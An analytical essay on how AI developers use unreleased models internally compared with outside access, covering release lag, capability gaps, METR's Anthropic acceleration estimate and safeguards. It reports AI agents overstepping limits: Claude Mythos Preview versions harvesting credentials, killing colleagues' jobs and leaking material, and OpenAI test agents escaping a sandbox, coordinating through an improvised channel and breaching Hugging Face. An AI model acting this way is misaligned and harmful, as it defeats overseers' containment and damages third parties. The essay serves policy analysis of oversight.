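# Internal Use and External Access: Whether AI Developers Bind Themselves by the Limits They Set for Others

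## How developers use their models before outsiders can

Before developers of advanced AI such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer a new model to customers, their staff test it, write software with it and use it for research, including research towards the next model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, puts this period of internal use at weeks or months. Some models may never be released.

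Internal use is any use of a model by the company that developed it, from safety testing to coding, research and business strategy. External access is use by anyone else, including members of the public, paying customers and selected partners. Restricted release is external access limited to customers or partners whom the developer or a government has approved.

Researchers define internal use differently. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, count only systems that a company keeps exclusively for itself. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this excludes models that customers also use but that do sensitive work inside the company, such as generating training data. The broader definition is better for comparing insiders with outsiders, because a developer can keep running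 a version with fewer filters for its own staff after it releases a model.

The developer's head start raises two questions. The first is whether the limits a developer sets for outsiders bind its own people as tightly. The second is whether growing internal-only capability gives early warning of exclusive control. Internal-only capability is what a developer can do with its own models that no outsider can do with any model available to them. Exclusive control is a lasting position in which one company, or a few people in it, can use decisive AI capabilities that nobody else can use or check. The answers to the two questions can differ, because a company could pull far ahead of everyone else while holding its staff to strict rules, or have lax rules but models no better than those on sale. A good reason for keeping a model from the public doesn't settle either question, because staff can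 still use the model for as long as the reason holds.

### From a training run to a public product

Developers train a model in two main steps. In pre-training, they feed it enormous amounts of text and other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they make it useful by showing it good examples and rewarding good answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, sets these steps out in order but adds that they overlap in practice. During training, developers save copies of the model, called snapshots or checkpoints. People can test these copies and even do their jobs with them before training ends.

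Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes what happens next in unusual detail. A system card is a long document on a model's abilities, tests and risks, and this was the first one Anthropic had published for a model it had decided not to release generally. The account is the company's own, although parts of it are unflattering.

At the snapshot stage, the model's users are the researchers who train and evaluate it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that they had several versions of Mythos Preview, including a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which evaluators used in some tests for dangerous abilities.

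With earlier models, Anthropic gave its wider staff access to a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Staff could then run it in coding tools where the model acts on its own, reading files, running commands and changing code on company systems. Anthropic was more careful with Mythos Preview because it saw signs of a large jump in ability. For 24 hours, only a small testing group could use the model, and the company kept it out of those coding tools. During that time, a team of alignment researchers (who study whether a model does what its makers intend), interpretability researchers (who study its inner workings) and security staff ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from colleagues. Security specialists tried to get the model to copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that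 a thief would need to run it. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and research leaders reviewed the findings. Anthropic opened an early version to its staff at large on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic counts a few dozen significant incidents after staff began using the model. Early versions searched the memory of running programs for credentials, and in several cases gained access to resources that the company had deliberately withheld. When a researcher asked one version to end a single test job, it ended similar jobs belonging to every other user. Another version posted internal material on a public website against the user's wishes. Anthropic concedes that it did not know the level of risk when it first let staff use these versions, and that its 24-hour review missed the most worrying behaviour. It changed the training several times in response, and reports that nearly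 all of the incidents involved earlier versions of the model.

Both sides of the argument over internal use can cite this episode as evidence. Weeks of real, monitored work revealed faults that a short test had missed, which is a good reason for a developer to use a model itself before letting others rely on it. But the faults occurred on the live systems of a leading AI company, weeks before it had announced the model.

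Before the announcement, Anthropic also gave the model to external testers, including government organisations, and shared early versions with some pilot users. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model and the start of a restricted release. Eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use Mythos Preview to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic restricted access because the model could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's own developers do not know about, in every major operating system and web browser. General access might have given attackers the same ability. The partners' terms limited them to cybersecurity work, while Anthropic's staff also used the model for everyday coding.

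Delaney and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview was in internal use for at least six weeks before its announcement, counting from 24 February to 7 April. This count excludes the time that researchers had already spent with snapshots of the model. Some outsiders also had access before the announcement. Anthropic wrote that day that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Staff may have had it only a few weeks before those partners, while everyone else had to wait much longer.

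On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 that had joined Project Glasswing at the start (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, on 9 June, it released its first Mythos-class model to the public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. The model was newer than Mythos Preview and came in two forms. Fable 5, for everyone, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, lacks the relevant safeguards. When a Fable 5 user asks about a blocked topic, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions and acknowledged that some of those requests would be harmless. The public therefore got a model of the same class 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff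 got Mythos Preview, except in the fields that had caused the alarm.

Outside access can also be withdrawn. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both new models, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching the models off for all customers. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, and that it had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's newest model, to vetted partners. By October 2026 Anthropic had made restricted release a standing arrangement, in which security professionals could apply for one of three tiers of access to its most capable models, with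 looser filters than the public gets.

### Four differences between insiders and outsiders

Insiders get a model earlier than outsiders or have a stronger one, as the dates of Mythos Preview show. Internal use can also involve fewer safeguards, wider permissions and more computing power.

How long developers have a model before outsiders do varies considerably. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023, though Delaney and colleagues think these periods have since shortened. They add that the trend might reverse, because a developer whose model speeds up AI research may not want to sell it to competitors.

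Safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters on answers, limit what a model will do for a user. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why developers loosen them for internal use. The users are employees rather than anonymous strangers, the company controls the environment, and an unrestricted model is more useful for research. This reasoning is sensible, but it depends heavily on trust in the employees.

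Permissions determine what the model and its user can access. A customer sends requests through an interface that meters and logs them. An employee may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, and the model itself may read the company's private code, change experimental code or launch training runs. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues had to treat this as informed speculation because there was no public evidence about the permissions of internal systems. The Mythos Preview incidents have since supplied some evidence, since the model took down colleagues' test jobs and must have had access to the servers running them.

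Computing power matters because many current models do better when they have longer to work on a problem. The same model can therefore achieve more for a user who can pay for more computing, and the developer decides how much of its own capacity to give its staff. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra computing at the time of use can raise a model's effective abilities far beyond what its training alone would suggest, and they want developers to disclose how much of it goes to the models that do sensitive internal work. Computing power is probably the hardest of the four differences to see from outside, because a customer and an employee may be using the same model.

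A public release ends the lead in time, at least for that model, but it can leave the other three differences unchanged.

### How the subject arose

Until 2025, many developers' safety policies and much of the work of outside evaluators focused on testing models before public release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, challenged this focus in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It accepted that pre-release tests suit cars, toys and medical devices, where the main risk falls on the consumer. But a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, even before its release. Thieves could steal the weights, or employees could secretly misuse the model. An AI agent pursuing goals that nobody intended could sabotage research or copy itself to outside machines. A test just before release comes too late to prevent these harms.

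METR compared work on unreleased models with research on dangerous pathogens, where society demands strong security long before anyone uses the results. It asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use, secure their models, monitor internal use, and tell the public how they manage the risks. It considered tests before release necessary but not enough.

METR was arguing from what could happen and pointed to no actual incident inside a developer. A sceptic at the time could have replied that the models were still too weak for most of it to matter, but that reply is harder to make after the spring of 2026. METR's minimum demand has also proved more difficult than it sounds. Anthropic's 24-hour review before wide internal use did not catch the worst behaviour.

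Research on what most authors call "internal deployment" grew quickly after METR's essay. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research published a long primer that warned of hidden concentrations of power. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examined European law in December, and a month later Kwon and Casper compared European and American rules. They also made one of the better arguments on the subject, that internal use shapes later external access. A company that uses its best current model to help build its next one is deciding, out of public view, what everyone else will get and when.

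By April 2026, when Delaney et al. and Charnock et al. both published their proposals, much of the discussion had moved from whether internal use is risky to what developers should disclose about it. Outsiders still know little about internal use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the systems that companies use only internally among the main gaps in what the public and policymakers know about AI development.

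## How far internal models run ahead of public ones

Two measures describe a developer's head start. Release lag is the time from when a model becomes generally available to staff until the public can use one at least as capable. Capability gap is the difference in score between the best internal model and the best public model on a given day. The gap can widen while the lag stays the same.

### Lag, gap and pace

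Suppose a developer's internal scores rise steadily by s points a year, and the public gets each model L years after the staff do. The best public score today is then the best internal score of L years ago. Internal scores have risen by s × L since that time, so the capability gap g is:

g = s × L

If models improve by 15 points a year, a four-month lag between internal use and public release gives a gap of 5 points. If progress speeds up to 1.9 times that pace, or 28.5 points a year, the gap almost doubles to 9.5 points, even though the lag is the same. To keep the gap at 5 points, the developer would have to release its models after about two months. If it cut the lag to three months, it would appear more open, but the gap would still grow to about 7 points.

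These numbers are illustrative. They use the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems).

Real models improve in jumps. If staff get a new model every six months, each 7.5 points better than the last, and the public gets it four months later, progress still averages 15 points a year. But the gap between internal and public models is 7.5 points for four months and then zero for two, an average of 5. A measurement on a single day therefore depends heavily on how recently the developer released a model.

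Epoch AI has published a lag and a gap for a different comparison, between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. It finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For both averages to fit the formula, the pace would have to be 24 points a year. Progress may have been that fast this year, or a few large jumps may have kept the averages from fitting. Either way, the formula is only a rough guide over periods this short.

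The pace of AI progress has also changed before. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering it, seem to have driven the change. Their scores jumped once and have since risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. Several other curves also fit the data well, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the precise growth rate.

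Outsiders can only measure the models they know about. To estimate the pace of progress inside a developer, someone has to see the scores of its unreleased models.

### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

METR got that access at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined how much AI was speeding up the company's AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better models. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

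METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. According to METR's report, as quoted by the blogger thezvi, the data Anthropic shared included benchmark scores for internal models, the computing power used in training, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. Anthropic held back a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

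METR's data included three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October respectively.

METR compared the models on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, ECI. Both use item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates how hard each test is and how able each model is. Anthropic adds non-public benchmarks, as it explains in a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Mythos #3*, so its scores differ from Epoch AI's and an AECI gap can't be converted into months using an ECI growth rate.

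METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. More broadly, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Members of the team disagreed about the evidence, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

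Including unreleased models raises this estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. It also makes it harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a single leap in otherwise steady progress, which, as thezvi points out, one could argue from public models alone. People who track only released products will therefore be late to notice when progress speeds up, especially if the release lag is long.

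METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI itself accounts for most of it, perhaps about 80 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the report. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Hiring is an obvious candidate. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of comments on the online forum LessWrong, observes that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

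So far AI mainly helps people do this research. METR understands that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest this could come soon. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck in computing power, data or new ideas that would stop further progress within 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

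Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects than METR measured. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

These self-reports are weak evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that it revealed little about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them, and cited its own research showing that people's answers to such surveys tend to be badly calibrated. A person who finishes a coding task in an hour instead of a day may sincerely report an enormous gain, even if the company then waits just as long for an experiment to finish. If staff really do 12 times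 as much work and the models improve only twice as fast, most of the extra work is not producing better models. METR treats the answers as consistent with a doubling but hard to interpret, which seems fair.

### Why the true figure could be lower or higher

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case some of the growth since then is catching up and 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone would be the better guide to its real progress.

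The catching-up explanation predates METR's report. Soon after Mythos Preview appeared, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that Anthropic had been behind on ECI and might have just caught up. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use and was perhaps five times as large, so Todd suggested that Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusual amount. Such an increase would make later progress arrive sooner without making it faster in the long run. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against this second explanation, although the data behind the finding are not public.

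METR's estimate also depends on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the lowest would mean that Anthropic has hardly accelerated.

METR gives several other reasons it could be wrong. AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low for reasons specific to the company, which would make the recent rate look higher by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated the practical effect of a new model. Many of the benchmarks are also nearly saturated, meaning that the best models have little room to improve their scores.

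I would not put much weight on the exact figure of 1.9.

The case for some acceleration is stronger because even the estimate for all developers together is well above 1 and because METR had expected diminishing returns to make a speed-up of this size unlikely.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but, METR writes, "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

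METR lists what it saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a developer gets from the same computing power), details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. As dprkay noticed, an Anthropic researcher's explanation of the acceleration was published as "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]". Readers can tell that at least one insider prefers an explanation other than AI, but they can't judge whether it is right.

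Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on the day of publication in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a trade-off, thought Anthropic had made the right decision, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

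The safety half of this defence is sound if the missing pages describe methods that competitors could copy. A list of techniques that doubled one company's pace would be valuable to all the others, including any that take fewer precautions. But the same redactions would also serve Anthropic's commercial interests, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders cannot tell which reason lay behind each deletion. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who fully trust its honesty must also rely on its judgement.

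METR was also in a somewhat awkward position. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject.

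Even so, the public learned more from this assessment than from Anthropic's own account. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### An average gap of about 5 points

METR measured the pace of progress, s, not the gap between the models available to staff and those available to the public. But its report charts AECI scores for Anthropic's public models and internal snapshots, and dates each snapshot by when most employees could use it, so readers can estimate the gap themselves.

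Brinton measured the gap between internal and public models in *If it's not safe for the public*, a LessWrong post of 24 November 2026, as part of an argument for limiting companies' internal research to released models. For each day from late February, when Anthropic's staff got an early Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got Model 4, he compared the best internal AECI score with the best public one. The average gap was about 5 points.

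Brinton also gives variants of 4.5 and 5.4 points. The higher one takes account of the weeks in June when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 to comply with the US government's order. The order widened the gap by removing the public's best Claude model. It did not improve the internal models, and Anthropic had not chosen to withhold anything, so a large gap does not prove that a developer is hoarding its models.

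Converting these points into time requires the slope of AECI itself. The recent trend on METR's chart is 29 points a year, according to dprkay. At that rate, 5 points is about two months of progress, and Brinton's variants range from 1.9 to 2.2 months.

The slope is uncertain. If 29 points a year is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15 points a year. METR's confidence interval would then put the recent rate between 23 and 43 points a year, so a 5-point gap would equal about 1.4 to 2.6 months of progress. At the old rate, the same progress would have taken Anthropic about four months.

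The two-month lead is an average, and the gap varied widely. The public waited 15 weeks for a Mythos-class model. But according to dprkay, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on the chart as two public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points above them, which is about three weeks of progress. He suspects that each pair came from the same pre-trained model. If so, Anthropic's staff had a large advantage in the spring and, at times in the summer, a fairly small one.

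The calculation has weaknesses. It comes from a forum post, covers one company over seven months, and starts on the day a large gap opened. The chart includes each snapshot only from the point when most employees could use it, so it omits the earlier period when a smaller group of researchers already had the model. This fits the definition of release lag but understates the head start of the people closest to training.

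Progress may also not have followed a steady trend. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a one-off jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that this fit the data quite well. If much of the spring gap came from one unusually large model, dividing the gap by a yearly rate won't give the time a competitor would need to catch up. dprkay also warns that the error bars are very big and the whole pattern might be noise.

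Brinton's gap compares Anthropic's internal models only with Anthropic's public ones, but outsiders can also buy models from OpenAI, Google and others. Whenever one of those was better than the best public Claude, the gap overstates the capability that only insiders had.

Benchmark scores, however, leave out the extra computing power that staff can use, which widens the gap. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, puts the companies' advantage in computing power at something like 10,000 times. He says this loosely and shows no calculation, so it is best taken as a claim that the advantage is enormous. A more concrete figure comes from an OpenAI chart, which dprkay reads as showing that a researcher at the 90th percentile of use was spending about $7,500 a day on AI by mid-August 2026, double the amount five weeks earlier. He assumes that OpenAI counted this at the prices customers pay, and its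 real costs may be a tenth of that. Few outsiders could sustain such spending, even with the same model.

### Unreleased models at other developers

Other companies have shown some of what their unreleased models can do, most strikingly in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

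In a comparable case, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers, according to an Axios report summarised in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. That a proof was presented does not mean other mathematicians have confirmed it.

Results like these are good evidence that a company has something the public lacks, but weak evidence of how far ahead it is. Nobody can place 722 manuscripts on the same scale as an index score, and a model might be extraordinary at mathematics and only slightly better at everything else. The results may also owe a lot to computing power. Measuring the model's own contribution would require giving a public model the same problems, resources and help from mathematicians.

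A series like Anthropic's requires scores for successive internal models on the same tests, the date staff could first use each model, and permission to publish this information. Epoch AI cannot produce such a series because it cannot run the internal models. METR could do so at Anthropic only because the company gave it access to its records, and METR's assessment covers no other developer.

OpenAI has since released part of what such a series would need. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on the company's pre-training progress and called for common limits across the industry, as Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) reports. But these figures leave out post-training and the computing power available to a model when it runs, so they do not measure the capability gap.

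Insiders describe a larger gap than Brinton's few points. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the more than two dozen people who spoke to Axios consider the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic far more capable than the public ones. They may be thinking of models newer than those on METR's chart, or of abilities that benchmarks measure poorly. They may also be exaggerating, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without scores.

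The same people described a debate inside both companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If a developer did that and kept improving its models, the release lag would grow by a day every day. At the recent AECI pace, the gap would widen by about 2.4 points a month, so in a little over two months it would grow by as much as the average gap Brinton found.

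## Which safeguards staff work without

A customer and an employee can send the same request to the same underlying model and get different results, because developers add safeguards in layers and can leave most of them out. Developers train the model to refuse some requests. Separate programs called classifiers filter its inputs and outputs. Developers also write standing instructions for how the model should behave, called a system prompt. A harness, the software that connects the model to tools such as a command line, limits what the model can do. Other models or people may also monitor its work.

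Evidence about how these layers differ inside a company is scattered across several sources. Kwon and Casper describe the industry in general terms. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reviews an attack that OpenAI's models carried out in July and lists protections that its customers' models had but its test models lacked. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* covers Anthropic's disclosures about its internal agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security at AI companies, lists the kinds of models those companies keep internal.

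In the table, "documented" means the named company has described the practice, and "general" means the claim is about the industry as a whole.

| | Outside user | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Trained into the model. General: Kwon and Casper | Missing from helpful-only versions. Documented: Anthropic |
| Input and output filters | On. Documented: OpenAI, Anthropic | Off in some tests of dangerous abilities. Documented: OpenAI. In everyday work: unknown |
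| Identity checks | Vetting for some less restricted models. Documented: OpenAI, Anthropic | The company knows its staff. Extra checks for particular models: unknown |
| Rate limits | Metered access. General: Kwon and Casper | Unknown |
| Logging and monitoring | Logged access. General: Kwon and Casper | Screening of every agent action. Documented: Anthropic. Monitoring of most coding agents. Documented: OpenAI |
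| Company code and systems | No access. General: Kwon and Casper | Access through coding agents. Documented: Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Starting the developer's training runs | No. General: Kwon and Casper | Possible with some internal systems. General: Kwon and Casper. Which staff can do so: unknown |

Access to the company's own systems is probably the most important of these differences. A customer's agent can damage the customer's files, but an employee's agent may work on the code the developer uses to build its next model. Kwon and Casper add that internal AI systems can call on one another, so a check on one model's answers may miss what several models do together.

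Monitoring may well be stricter for staff than for customers. Anthropic screens every action its internal agents attempt, usually within seconds. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These are Anthropic's own figures. Some of the blocked actions may have been harmless, and the figures don't show how many harmful ones got through.

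Before July, OpenAI also monitored the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, for what it calls "a significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents.

Outsiders know much less about which filters apply to employees' everyday work. An employee who fixes a bug with an internal model may face the same classifiers as a customer, or none. Outsiders can't tell which from the companies' accounts of monitoring, because a system that looks for agents attacking company servers might not flag an employee's question about pathogens.

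Some outsiders also work with fewer safeguards than the public does. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals GPT-5.4 Cyber and GPT-5.5 Cyber, which it trained to be more permissive on security work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'.

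### Helpful-only models

A helpful-only model complies with nearly any request, because the developer removed its refusals or never trained them in. It otherwise has much the same knowledge and skills as the released version. If someone asked both models how to make a virus more dangerous, the released model should decline and the helpful-only one would try to answer.

Researchers need a helpful-only model, one that doesn't refuse requests, to measure dangerous capabilities. Suppose a released model refuses 80 of the 100 questions in a test of hazardous biology and answers the other 20 correctly. Its score is 20, but its real ability could be anywhere from 20 to 100. A helpful-only version attempts all 100 questions. If it gets 75 right, the developer learns that refusals were withholding about 55 correct answers, which a criminal could get by finding a way around them.

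Filters distort a test in the same way. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident explains that the company turns off its classifiers when it measures hacking ability, to find out the most a model can do before designing safeguards for release. The model still has any refusals it learned in training, so turning off the classifiers doesn't make it helpful-only.

Developers keep other unusual versions of their models too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes "model organisms", which researchers train to cheat or deceive so that they can study the behaviour. Researchers also give some models extra training on material such as biological data, to see how dangerous they could become if someone modified them after release. The essay warns that a small variant built for safety research may never go through a full set of tests.

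These are good reasons to let a few evaluators use unrestricted models in a sealed environment for the length of a test, but much weaker reasons to turn safeguards off for everyday work. A programmer speeding up a database doesn't need a model that will explain nerve agents. Filters do block some harmless requests from staff, as Anthropic concedes about Fable 5, and this hinders their work. But a developer could loosen the filter that gets in the way and leave the others on. Security engineers have a stronger claim to exemptions, because defending a system can require the same techniques as attacking one.

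It is unclear how often staff use helpful-only models outside testing. Kwon and Casper write that developers often use them for research and development, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls them common among staff and in evaluations. Neither source gives numbers or shows that employees use them for ordinary coding.

The models are also attractive to thieves, who would not need to remove any refusals. *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges that security at the leading companies could probably stop criminal gangs but not a capable state. It cites a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. The essay proposes stronger security by default for any internal model riskier than the company's best public one.

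### How much computing power staff use

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That is about 720,000 agent-hours a day, or as many hours as 90,000 people would work in an eight-hour day. An agent may achieve much more or much less than a person in an hour, so these figures measure activity rather than useful work.

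OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'.

The growth extends beyond researchers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that every department, including legal and recruiting, now uses the coding agent Codex as its main AI tool. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median use among active staff grew 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in legal. The heaviest 1 per cent of users regularly ran many agents in parallel, for a total of more than 60 hours of agent work in a day.

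Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI raised the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. The article gives neither the starting share nor the current one, so the figure shows how fast internal coding grew but not how much of OpenAI's computing power it uses. The 56-fold rise in researchers' use makes growth on this scale plausible, although it measures something different.

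These volumes matter for the comparison with outsiders because equal access to a model does not produce equal capability. One reason is that a user with more computing power can try a hard problem more often. If a model has a probability p of solving the problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the model succeeds 1 per cent of the time and each attempt costs $6. A customer who spends $60 gets 10 attempts and has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success. Someone who spends $600 gets 100 attempts and a 63 per cent chance, and at $7,000 success is almost certain.

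The price per attempt is invented, but the two larger budgets come from OpenAI. It reports that its median researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices it charges customers, and gives a round figure of $7,000 for the 90th percentile. Over 250 working days, the larger budget comes to at least $1.75 million for one person. So even under a rule that gave everyone the same model on the same day, OpenAI's staff could still do more with it.

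The formula exaggerates the advantage when the user can't recognise a correct answer. Recognising one is easy for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, but hard for a business strategy. The formula also assumes that p is above zero. Some problems are beyond a model however many times it tries, and a bigger budget then produces only more failed attempts.

Staff may also get a better model and a bigger budget at about the same time. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending levelled off at around $150 in early July, then began to climb steeply late in the month. His best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

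### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size, which it never intended to release, on ExploitGym. In this test, a model must find and exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the tests without classifiers and meant to keep the agents off the internet.

Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but the agents rarely gave up on them. They exploited previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service to reach the internet, and also used the service to exchange messages and divide up the work. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 per cent were among the unsolved 198. OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible had used an exceptionally large amount of computing power on reasoning, so the resources that make internal research productive also helped the agents persist.

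To find the answers, the agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack.

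Hugging Face suffered the most, but the attacks also affected other outsiders. The agents used login details that several Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and launched further attacks from it, although Modal said its own platform remained secure. They also stored stolen credentials in someone's account at a company that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

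Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests four days later and announced this on 21 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were misusing the same internal service, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. The service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, then restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

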